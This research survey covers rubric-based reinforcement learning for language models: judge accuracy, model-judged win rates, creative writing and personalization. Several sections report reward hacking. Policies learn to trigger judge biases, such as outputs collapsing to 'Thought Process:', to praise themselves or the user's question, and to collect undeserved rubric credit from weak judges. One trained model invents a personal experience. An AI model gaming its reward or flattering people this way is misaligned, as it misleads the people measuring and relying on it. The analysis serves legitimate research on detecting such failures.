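Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write video scripts from short creative requests. One version trained on a fixed rubric for each request, and the other on rubrics that changed when every sampled script met a criterion. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which version had written which. Three students rated each pair. The majority preferred the version with changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the one with fixed rubrics in 13. The other nine pairs were ties or had no majority. If those count as half a win each, the score is

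(38 + 4.5) / 60 = 70.8 percent

with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60.0 to 80.8.

The students agreed with one another fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the confidence interval accounts only for the choice of scripts, not for differences between training runs, because each method's scripts for each type of video came from a single run. Professional screenwriters might also judge the scripts differently.

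The 70.8 percent here and the experts' 70.0 percent measure different things. The students saw no scripts from the untrained model, so they could have voted the same way even if training on fixed rubrics had made the scripts worse and changing the rubrics had undone only part of the damage. GPT-5.4 scored the fixed-rubric version 8.3 points out of 100 above the untrained model, but it also wrote the rubrics.

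### Do rubrics pick the answers that people prefer?

Tests of the judge alone give less direct evidence. In the test that Gunjal and colleagues built from damaged copies of answers, judges of several sizes scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. The rubric made every judge more accurate and helped the smallest most. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, but less.

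The way the researchers made the rejected answers helps explain this success. A language model, o3, planned how to make the clinician-approved answer worse, then rewrote it. The researchers suggested removing safety warnings, replacing specific advice with generalities or making the tone dismissive. Rubrics are well suited to detecting such changes. If a criterion requires a dose, for example, a copy without the dose fails it. The better rubrics were probably written with the approved answer as the reference, in which case they partly described the answer that the judge was meant to pick.

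The scoring also favours rubrics, because it again counts ties as errors and rubrics produce fewer ties. In a real choice, each answer usually has strengths the other lacks, and a reader has to decide which matter more.

Results on harder pairs are much less encouraging. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people experienced in evaluating language models used rubrics to judge 100 pairs of answers. With rubrics written by Gemini, they picked the preferred answer 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge was 83.0 percent with human-written rubrics and 54.0 percent with generated ones. The researchers conclude that the quality of the rubric limits accuracy more than the judge's reasoning does. The human result supports this conclusion, since even experienced evaluators did poorly with generated rubrics.

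The sample is small, though, and *Rubricon* (2026), which introduces a method for refining rubrics, notes that the benchmark's creators deliberately chose difficult pairs. Rubricon's rubrics matched expert-written ones most closely, with a 9 percent relative lead over the next best method. But its lead over the next best method at picking the preferred answer was only half a percentage point.

Rubrics can match human preferences better if the model writing them learns from human choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tests rubrics on people's choices between long research reports. Rubrics written for the specific query predicted those choices better than general rubrics defined by people. But rubrics written by GPT-5 missed finer preferences, as did rubrics from a model trained to imitate GPT-5's. Rewarding the rubric writer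 for agreeing with human choices widened the gap in scores between accepted and rejected reports. This test is stronger evidence than the one with damaged copies because it used real human choices, but it doesn't measure what people think of a policy trained on the rubrics.

### Better at ranking pairs, worse at training

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* suggests that a scorer can pick preferred answers more often without being the better training reward. On RewardBench, checklist scores picked the better answer in 90.0 percent of chat pairs, 80.7 percent of hard chat pairs, 71.4 percent of safety pairs and 88.5 percent of reasoning pairs. The reward model ArmoRM scored 96.9, 76.8, 90.5 and 97.3 percent on the same sets, beating the checklists on all but hard chat. Another reward model, Skywork, led the checklists by 9 points on hard chat, 22 on safety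 and 10 on reasoning.

Training reversed the scorers' order on instruction following. On IFEval, which a program grades, the starting model averaged 77.3. Training on checklist scores raised that to 78.6, while training with either reward model lowered it to 76.0. The checklist policy also did best on FollowBench, as reported above. Viswanathan and colleagues say this fits earlier findings that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in training. But training with Skywork, the most accurate of the three scorers on hard chat, safety and reasoning, produced the highest AlpacaEval score. Accuracy on stored pairs therefore matched the AlpacaEval result but not the instruction-following results, and three scorers are too few to establish a general rule.

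The two tests also used different kinds of checklist. A model wrote the RewardBench checklists without seeing any attempted answers, whereas the recommended training checklists were based on several attempts. The RewardBench scores may therefore understate how well the training checklists would rank pairs of answers.

Accuracy and training value can also differ for more general reasons. First, the stored pairs may cover prompts that training doesn't. The checklists did worst on safety, but Viswanathan and colleagues had removed toxic conversations from their training data, so those mistakes had little effect on training. Second, training gives some pairs more weight than others. Viswanathan and colleagues trained only on the pairs with the largest differences. A scorer that judges large differences reliably but small ones poorly would be less accurate on the full set, yet still get most of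 the useful training pairs right.

Most importantly, accuracy counts an error by how often it occurs in the stored answers, and training can make that error far more common. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers contain self-praise, and the reward adds 0.5 to those answers whatever their quality. If the stored pairs come from this model, self-praise appears in exactly one of the two answers in

2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 2 percent

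of pairs, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most 2 points. Under the formula used by Zhang and colleagues, training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β). At β = 0.1, the bonus alone multiplies the odds of self-praise by e⁵, or about 148. If self-praise is otherwise unrelated to the reward, its share after training is

(0.01 × 148) / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99) ≈ 60 percent

A scorer with 98 percent accuracy on stored pairs could still train a policy that praises itself in most of its answers. A scorer can also make many mistakes on those pairs without having a consistent flaw for the policy to exploit.

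The same gap appears in milder form in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where the rubric made every judge more accurate but barely improved the policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

### When a language model stands in for the reader

The co-scientist study is useful for assessing model-judged win rates because experts and language models compared the same plans. Goel and colleagues measured agreement with the experts' majority vote using Cohen's κ:

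κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters here because most judges favoured the trained model. Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with the experts 78 percent of the time on which plan better met the requirements. But κ was slightly negative, because both favoured the trained model's plan so often that chance alone would have produced about 80 percent agreement.

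The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts about which plan was better overall, and how often each judge preferred the trained model's plan in three fields. Goel and colleagues trained a separate policy for each field. The preprints come from eight quantitative subjects.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | κ | Machine learning | Preprints | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 | 62.2% | 55.9% | 60.7% |
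| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 80.0% | 64.8% | 69.1% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 | 51.8% | 29.3% | 28.5% |

A majority vote of the three models agreed with the experts 69.2 percent of the time (κ = 0.30), less often than GPT-5-Thinking alone. The margins of error on κ are about 0.2, so the order of the first two judges is uncertain. Part of the disagreement must also come from the experts, who often disagreed among themselves.

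Averaging over many plans works better. In machine learning, the three win rates average 65 percent, not far from the experts' 70. Goel and colleagues also conclude that a model's verdict on one plan is noisy but that many verdicts together contain a useful signal. But averaging reduces only random errors, so a bias that all the judges share remains no matter how many plans they compare.

In the other two fields, the result depends on whether the judges used the rubric. With the rubric, the three models' average score rose from 27.3 to 30.6 percent for preprints and from 39.6 to 45.0 percent for medicine. Without it, the win rates averaged 50 and 53 percent, so the judges showed almost no preference. Claude-4-Sonnet gave the trained policies higher rubric scores in both fields but chose their plans in fewer than a third of comparisons. No experts judged plans in these fields, so it is unclear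 which measure is closer to what a physician or physicist would prefer. The 12 to 22 percent improvements that Goel and colleagues report across the three fields are gains in rubric score.

Even rubric scores depend on who grades. When most experts judged that a trained model's plan met a criterion, the grading models agreed only 29 to 46 percent of the time. When most experts judged that it didn't, the grading models agreed at least 89 percent of the time. A model's rubric scores can therefore be compared with one another, but not with a human grader's.

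Long plans tend to earn higher rubric rewards, even from an unbiased judge, because they are likely to address more criteria. Goel and colleagues countered this with their word limit. AlpacaEval instead adjusts for length after the comparisons, which can reverse a result. In the table, "imitation" means training on a larger model's answers. The fixed-quality ratings come from a judge that scored every answer on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty.

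| Training, from Viswanathan and colleagues | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Imitation | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Fixed-quality ratings | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Checklists | 36.2 | 37.1 |

By the raw win rate, imitation does as well as checklists, and fixed-quality ratings barely help. After the correction, imitation does worse than no training, and fixed-quality ratings do better than checklists. The results also depend on the benchmark, as imitation raised the raw AlpacaEval score by 2.6 points but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 51.3 to 32.6.

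The corrected figure can still mislead, because readers sometimes need the longer answer and a correction for length doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding. It also doesn't adjust for other habits, such as the one Liu and Wang found of ending answers with a claim to have met every requirement.

Using a different judge from the one in training is a sensible check only if the answers stay the same. *Autorubric* describes a check with GPT-5.4-mini on newly generated responses. The result pointed in the same direction as the original, but the researchers call it inconclusive because both the judge and the responses had changed.

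A model-judged win rate can stand in for human preference when the gain is large and the judge has been compared with people on the same kind of answer. It cannot confirm a gain of a few points, or any gain in a field where nobody has made that comparison. Estimating a win rate to within 5 points with human judges takes nearly 400 independent judgments, or almost 300 hours at the 45 minutes Goel and colleagues allowed for each.

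## Do the gains hold in creative work and where good answers differ?

A rubric for a medical question can list facts that any good answer must contain. Two good stories about a lighthouse keeper may have little else in common, so a criterion that suits one may be irrelevant to the other. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric writer to mark critical facts and safety checks as essential and style as optional, but in fiction, style may be most of what a reader cares about.

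Stories also fit the definition of a rubric poorly. Chen and colleagues want criteria to be independent and verdicts to be reproducible. But a surprise ending works only if earlier scenes prepare for it, so a judge can't grade the two separately. Readers will also differ over whether an ending is moving. How much they differ depends on the task. The students who compared video scripts agreed fairly well, while the experts who compared research plans often did not.

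### Rubrics for tone and empathy

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, collected more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both. Some apply to one prompt, others to a type of task or a whole dataset. Short programs check countable constraints. For creative and emotional prompts, experts named the qualities they wanted, and the researchers then gathered examples and generated matching tasks. Their general rubric for such prompts has three criteria: connection with the user, insight and writing quality. The judge scores each one on a scale instead of answering yes or no.

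The reward is also more than a weighted sum, because failing a critical criterion can cancel the points for everything else, and further improvement on one criterion adds fewer and fewer points beyond a threshold. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 prompts and compared it with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | DeepSeek-V3 |
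|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing V3 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| WritingBench | 75.7 | 80.1 | 74.1 |
| Judgemark V2 | 56.2 | 69.2 | 61.3 |
| EQ-Bench3 (emotional intelligence) | 73.4 | 79.6 | 75.6 |
| IFEval | 83.6 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| Collie (constrained writing) | 35.8 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.7 | 60.8 | 60.9 |

The average gain is 5.2 points, but Judgemark contributes the most, and it tests how well a model grades writing rather than how well it writes. Without Judgemark, the average gain falls to 3.9 points and the lead over DeepSeek-V3 falls from 2.4 points to 1.5. A program grades IFEval, while language models usually grade the two writing benchmarks and EQ-Bench3, but Huang and colleagues don't name the judges they used. They also collected human feedback on responses and report that the benchmarks did not consistently reflect it, but they give no figures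 for that feedback. The gains of about four points on the writing benchmarks are therefore not evidence that people prefer the model's writing.

One of their published examples shows how loosely a style criterion can constrain a policy. The rubric rewards a plain narrative in short, simple sentences, with understated emotion and no clichés. The untrained model, when asked when it had felt most alive, replied that it has no personal experiences and offered to help the user reflect. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, on which its body was "a symphony of ache" and the valley a mosaic of forests and lakes. This is livelier, but not plain or restrained. The story is also invented. The rubric rewards sounding authentic but has no criterion for whether the speaker could have had the experience.

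Reward hacking also occurred with creative rubrics, as the policy learned in early runs to exploit particular criteria. Huang and colleagues examined responses with unusually high rewards and wrote a new rubric to penalize the tricks they found. Under this rubric, a response scores zero if it opens by praising the user's question or praises itself. They report that the new rubric prevented collapses and allowed longer training.

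### Creative training against instruction training

Huang and colleagues found that training on one kind of rubric can hurt performance on the other kind of task, which they call the seesaw effect. Training only on creativity and empathy rubrics lowered scores on IFEval by 5.9 points and on Collie by 6.0. Training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the EQ-Bench3 score by 2.2. This may be because one set of rubrics rewards exact compliance with a format, while the other penalizes anything formulaic.

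Huang and colleagues' remedy is to train in two stages. The policy first learns to follow constraints, using programs and fixed rubrics. It then trains on creative and social prompts, using reference answers and prompt-specific criteria. After both stages, IFEval was only 1.9 points below its starting value and Collie was 4.5 above. Huang and colleagues call the schedule pragmatic, not definitive. They say that mixing the tasks often reduced overall performance, but they publish no scores for a mixed run. It's therefore unclear whether the order of the stages matters or whether any training on constraints would have protected the IFEval and Collie scores.

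The final model also lost 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 4.3 on a coding benchmark, although gains in mathematics kept its average reasoning score almost unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues had found that GPQA-Diamond scores improved after training on scientific rubrics, so the effect of rubric training on exam scores probably depends on the rubrics' subject.

### Criteria mined from each writing request

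*Writer-R1* by Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) generates rubrics from the writing request alone. Qwen3-32B first proposes 15 to 20 possible criteria, at least half of them specific to the request. It then merges overlapping criteria until five to eight remain. Finally, it describes five to eight levels of performance for each criterion, with each level covering two points. The reward is the total score divided by the maximum. A criterion with eight levels can earn 16 points and one with five levels only 10, so a criterion with more levels has more weight in the reward, even if it matters less.

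Unlike the policies described so far, this one receives the rubric before it answers. A separate 4-billion-parameter model supplies rubrics for new requests. Zhao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to imitate the best of five answers from Qwen3-32B on about 15,000 prompts. They then trained them with rubric rewards on another 4,000 prompts.

On WritingBench, graded by the benchmark's own 7-billion-parameter critic model, the smaller policy rose from 0.681 to 0.863 and the larger from 0.713 to 0.871. Most of the smaller policy's 0.182 gain came from imitation with mined rubrics, which added 0.135, while reinforcement learning with rubric rewards added 0.047. Rubrics can also help without any training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 when it answered directly and 0.864 when it revised its drafts against rubrics from the small generator.

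Most of WritingBench covers practical writing in fields such as finance, law and education. One of its six areas is literature and art, for which Zhao and colleagues also publish grades from three other language models. LongWriter-Zero-32B is a larger model that other researchers trained with rewards for quality, length and format.

| Judge, literature and art only | Qwen3-4B | Writer-R1-4B | Qwen3-8B | Writer-R1-8B | LongWriter-Zero-32B |
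|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench critic | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Every judge scores the trained policies above their starting points, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the judge. For the smaller policy, the gain ranges from 0.09 with GLM-5.1 to 0.20 with the critic, and only the critic scores that policy clearly above LongWriter-Zero-32B. With the other three judges, the gains are also slightly smaller in literature than across the whole benchmark.

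The rubric rewards themselves seem to have helped more in literature than in most areas. They added 0.07 in literature, compared with 0.047 overall. When Qwen3-32B wrote each rubric in a single step instead, they added 0.13 in literature and again 0.047 overall. These scores come only from the critic, which overrates the trained policies, so they may be too high.

Four human experts also graded anonymized answers using the benchmark's criteria. Their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller policy and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger. Nobody asked the experts which of two pieces they would rather read, and the published averages cover the whole benchmark.

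On HelloBench, a test of long answers graded by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the gains were only 0.059 and 0.051. In dialogue, the smaller policy's score rose from 0.646 to 0.685, but the larger policy's fell from 0.725 to 0.717. These dialogue results only weakly support using the method in conversation.

### How the gains compare with those in medicine

Scores from different papers can't be compared, because the models, prompts and judges all differ. In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair comparison. They trained Qwen3 models separately on RubricHub's writing, chat, health and science prompts. They used gpt-oss-120b as the training judge throughout and followed each benchmark's own evaluation protocol.

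Ordinary rubric training improved a 4-billion-parameter model about as much in practical writing as in medicine, raising its WritingBench score by 14.8 points and its HealthBench score by 14.6. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it raised the HealthBench score by 14.1 points but left the Creative Writing V3 score almost unchanged, at 64.9 before training and about 65.0 after, based on the reported margins.

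The smaller model probably did improve on Creative Writing V3. Hou and colleagues ran ordinary rubric training with budgets matched to their own method, and those runs averaged 57.7 and 58.2 over the two writing benchmarks, up from 48.2 before training. If their WritingBench scores were close to the main run's 70.9, their Creative Writing V3 scores rose by four or five points, about a third of the gain on WritingBench.

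This difference probably arises because WritingBench also uses criteria written for each request, so a policy trained on prompt-specific rubrics is tested much as it was trained. The two benchmarks diverged even more clearly under imitation training, which raised the smaller model's WritingBench score by 10.3 points but lowered its Creative Writing V3 score by 7.3. Averaging them into a single "writing" score can therefore hide a loss in fiction.

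Hou and colleagues' own method changes which responses the policy learns from. Early in training, it finds important criteria that the policy keeps missing and adds up to five to the prompt as hints. It keeps the hinted responses that score above the unhinted average on the full rubric, and trains the policy to produce them without the hints. Later, the hints stop and ordinary GRPO continues. This raised the larger model's Creative Writing V3 score to 71.0, six points above ordinary rubric training, which suggests that the policy had been held back partly because it rarely found the better responses by itself.

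Creative writing was also more sensitive to how training used the hints. RuscaRL, an earlier method, puts responses written with and without hints in the same GRPO group. In Hou and colleagues' runs with the larger model, it raised the HealthBench score by 7.1 points but lowered the Creative Writing V3 score from 64.9 to 42.8.

For instruction following, the only comparison within one trained model is the one from Huang and colleagues above. Its benchmarks use different scales, so it doesn't show which kind of task gained more.

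### Does rubric training make answers more alike?

A judge that grades one response at a time can't detect repetition across responses. Even if every story opens with rain on a window, the score for each one may still be justified.

Rubric rewards need not reduce variety. Under the exp(r/β) formula of Zhang and colleagues, two kinds of story with equal rewards keep their relative shares. A slight bias is enough to upset the balance, though. Suppose half of a model's stories end sadly and half happily, and the judge gives sad endings 0.05 more. At β = 0.05, the share of sad endings rises to

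e / (1 + e) ≈ 73 percent

and at β = 0.01 it reaches 99 percent. A preference too small to matter in any one grade can decide how nearly every story ends.

There are few measurements. Yang and colleagues tracked the entropy of the policy's word choices. Between steps 300 and 600 of their science run, it averaged 0.295 with the full rubric, 0.347 when they dropped random criteria at each step, and 0.356 when they dropped similar criteria together. The order was the same in medicine, with smaller differences. These results, along with the repeated headers and placeholder lists in the late responses, suggest that a fixed rubric reduced variety. But none of the prompts were creative, and the comparison between training methods doesn't show how far each policy's entropy fell from the untrained model's.

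Entropy is also a poor measure of variety in stories, because a model can tell the same story in different words, and random wording can be bad. In Hou and colleagues' writing run, hints raised entropy from 0.9 to 3.5 as scores improved. Entropy stayed high when they kept the hints throughout training, but the writing score later fell 2.8 points from its peak, whereas removing the hints let entropy decline while scores kept rising.

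Hou and colleagues also measured variety directly by having six responses to each creative prompt judged together on five aspects of diversity, in three random orders. Their method scored 5.8 percent higher than the untrained Qwen3-4B. In the same case study, ordinary rubric training made coherence and style worse. These results are encouraging for rubric training with hints, but they come from one small model, and a reader might not notice a 5.8 percent difference in a judge's score.

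### When people want different things

Variety across responses doesn't determine which response a particular person should get. If 60 percent of users want a short answer and 40 percent want a complete one, a developer might set the rubric weights to 0.6 for brevity and 0.4 for completeness. A short but incomplete answer then scores 0.6, while a complete but long one scores 0.4. Every update that compares the two favours the short one, so sustained training leads the model to give nearly everyone short answers, including the 40 percent who wanted complete ones.

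A prompt-specific rubric helps when the user states a preference, but not when two users send the same prompt and want different things. Rubric-writing models trained on preference pairs have the same limit if the data combine many people's choices with no record of who made each one.

The obvious remedy is to fit the rubric to the person, and *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for grading. Its system, PARL, reads some of a user's past writing and proposes criteria for that user's style and content. It then keeps only the criteria that nearly all of those texts satisfy, or all of them under the strictest setting. This removes criteria based on features of a single text, such as the topic of one review.

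Many of the surviving criteria might still describe any competent writer. Qiu and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the rubrics. They take a text the user really wrote, y, and imitations y′ from several personalization systems, and calculate

Γ = product over all imitations of σ(κ[S(y) − S(y′)])

where S is the average score under the rubric, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and κ sets how sharply the result responds to a difference. Suppose κ is 10 and there are three imitations. If the real text leads each by 0.2, Γ is 0.88³, or about 0.68. If one imitation leads the real text by 0.2 instead, Γ drops to about 0.09. The rubric writer therefore gains little from criteria that expose most imitations but miss one.

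The experiments show that such rubrics can identify a person's own writing. They may not capture what that person wants to read, since someone who writes blunt two-line reviews may prefer long, careful ones from others. The consistency check also discards habits that depend on the occasion, such as being formal with an employer and joking with friends. But Qiu and colleagues have a good reason to rely on a user's history, because outside annotators can only guess at that user's preferences.

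No published study seems to train a policy on rubrics fitted to particular users or groups. PARL uses reinforcement learning to improve the rubric writer, not a model that answers the user. Researchers have gone further in personalizing reward models, and Qiu and colleagues describe earlier systems that split the reward into a part shared by everyone and a part specific to each user.

The policy in *Writer-R1* reads the rubric before writing, as a personalized version would need to do. In principle, one user could add brevity to the rubric and another could add detail, and the same policy could serve both. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, though, the rubric depends only on the request.

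## Is the judge or the rubric to blame when progress stops?

A reward can rise without any gain in quality for two reasons. The judge may mark criteria as met when they aren't, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric leaves out something that matters. The first problem requires a better judge and the second requires better criteria, so a developer who misidentifies the cause will try to fix the wrong part of the system.

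In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested separately for judge error and omissions in the rubric. To measure judge error, they had the training judge and three stronger models grade the same responses with the same rubric, so any difference in score comes from the judges. To find what the rubric omits, they had the stronger models compare pairs of responses with and without the rubric.

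They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 scientific ones, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used gpt-oss-120b, which is stronger and more expensive. The four runs otherwise had the same settings. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed the reference panel.

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues checked several candidate judges against the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained model's responses. The table gives each judge's errors as percentages of all its verdicts.

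| Judge | Wrongly credits, medicine | Wrongly credits, science | Wrongly rejects, medicine | Wrongly rejects, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The weaker judges err mostly by accepting criteria that the panel rejects. Qwen3-30B-A3B accepts many such criteria but hardly ever rejects one that the panel accepts. The co-scientist study used a version of this model as its training judge, under a stricter grading procedure.

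The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against medical and scientific experts, who had graded other models' answers on about 3,200 criteria per field. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, gpt-oss-120b about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this measure, gpt-oss-120b grades as well as the models on the panel, and GPT-4o-mini is only about four to seven points worse. Experts may disagree with the panel on some of the verdicts counted as GPT-4o-mini's errors.

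### How much new credit is undeserved?

As training goes on, the judge credits the policy with more criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues asked how much of this new credit is wrong. Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge accepts it at one checkpoint after rejecting it at the previous one. The exploitation rate is then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

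In the acidosis example, suppose the judge starts to credit the right dose (weight 1.0), the calculation (0.7) and the warning about overcorrection (0.9). If the warning is the only one that all three panel models reject, the rate is 0.9 / 2.6, or 35 percent. A criterion that only two models reject doesn't count as an error, which keeps the rate low.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave these models higher scores.

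The starting rate is roughly what GPT-4o-mini's ordinary mistakes would produce. By the panel's grading, the untrained model earns about 25 percent of the available medical points. GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejects 6.8 percent of all criteria and wrongly credits 10.3 percent. If the untrained model also meets about 25 percent of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini credits 25 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 28.5 percent of all criteria, and 36 percent of that credit (10.3 / 28.5) is wrong.

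The rise to 65 percent may mean that the policy is learning what the judge wrongly accepts, or that it is running out of real improvements. The panel's score for this run rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. When few real gains remain, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit even if they are no more frequent. Even a policy that had stopped changing would earn some new credit at each checkpoint, because its sampled answers vary. The exploitation rate therefore shows that the policy is gaining little of value from the reward, but it doesn't by itself show that the policy has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Yang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by tracking the share of criteria, new or old, that the training judge credits and the reference judge rejects.

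A high error rate alone shouldn't make quality fall. In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, distinguish random errors from errors that the policy can learn to trigger. If a judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion with probability ρ₊ and wrongly rejects a met one with probability ρ₋, regardless of how the response is written, then

expected verdict = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × true verdict

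Under the same 25 percent assumption, GPT-4o-mini has a ρ₊ of about 0.14 and a ρ₋ of about 0.27 in medicine, so the factor in brackets is about 0.59. Errors of this size would weaken the training signal by about 40 percent but would not reverse its direction.

Errors that depend on the response are more dangerous. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge tended to accept answers that opened with a stock reasoning phrase, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Wang and colleagues had already shown, by planting biases in a judge, that judge error alone can make reward and quality diverge. Their policy was slower to exploit a bias when it had trouble producing the rewarded feature. When asked directly, the untrained model produced the rewarded format in 66 percent of trials and each of the other three features in at least 95 percent. The format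 also spread most slowly once exploitation began.

A test on HealthBench suggests that the weak judge made the policy somewhat worse than a stronger one would have. GPT-4.1 graded answers to 1,000 of the benchmark's conversations, and the untrained model scored 0.214. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the score peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316, so it had levelled off, although Mahmoud and colleagues describe this run as still improving at its last checkpoint.

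The better judge therefore prevented most of the decline and raised the peak by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. This improvement is useful, but even training with the weak judge had added 7.8 points by its peak.

### Three kinds of mistake

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three groups of similar size.

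In 36.0 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. For instance, one criterion required at least three items with an explanation of each, and the judge accepted several examples without checking for the explanations. In 34.6 percent, the judge credited the response with something it hadn't stated, such as the reason for a recommendation when the response gave only the recommendation. In the remaining 29.4 percent, the judge accepted a related concept in place of the one the criterion named.

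GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportion of each kind of mistake was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics, not blind spots of one model. The stable proportions are some evidence that the policy didn't learn a particular trick, since a trick should make one kind of mistake more common. But the same pair of models diagnosed and sorted every case, which may have made the two judges look more alike than they are.

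The first kind of mistake comes partly from the rubric. The grading instructions told the judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, but both judges often didn't. A rubric writer could avoid many of these cases by splitting compound criteria into separate ones. Judge error and rubric error are therefore less distinct than the experiment's design implies, because vague or compound criteria are harder to judge.

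### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Calculating the exploitation rate requires three expensive models to grade every test response. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how far the policy's ordinary answers still are from those it would give if it could read the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric along with the prompt and writes ten responses. The same policy then calculates how probable each response is with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is

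Δ = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt, rubric)] / number of tokens

The gap is normally negative because a response written to fit the rubric is less probable when the policy isn't shown the rubric. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric.

This works as a target because the policy follows a visible rubric well. The panel scored the untrained medical model at 0.75 when it was shown the rubric. When the rubric was hidden, training with GPT-4o-mini never raised the policy's score above 0.38. The model could therefore meet most of the criteria from the start, but it lacked information about what they were.

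In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations between 0.91 and 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time. With the larger policies included, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's scale, whereas stopping where the training judge's score peaked lost between 0.45 and 1.81. The gap is an accurate signal, but late training with the weak judge lowered the rubric score only modestly.

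A developer can thus get the warning that the training log doesn't provide. But the gap measures how far the policy is from a version of itself that follows the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric rewards the wrong things. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even as the answers got worse by another measure.

### What a better judge did not fix

For that measure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the final medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b with those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they compared the answers without it.

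The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The last column gives the changes when the same two models answered HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
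| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges agreed on the direction of the main changes, and each compared every pair of answers in both orders. The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so smarter graders can't explain the reversal. Something in the rubric made them favour answers they rated worse without it.

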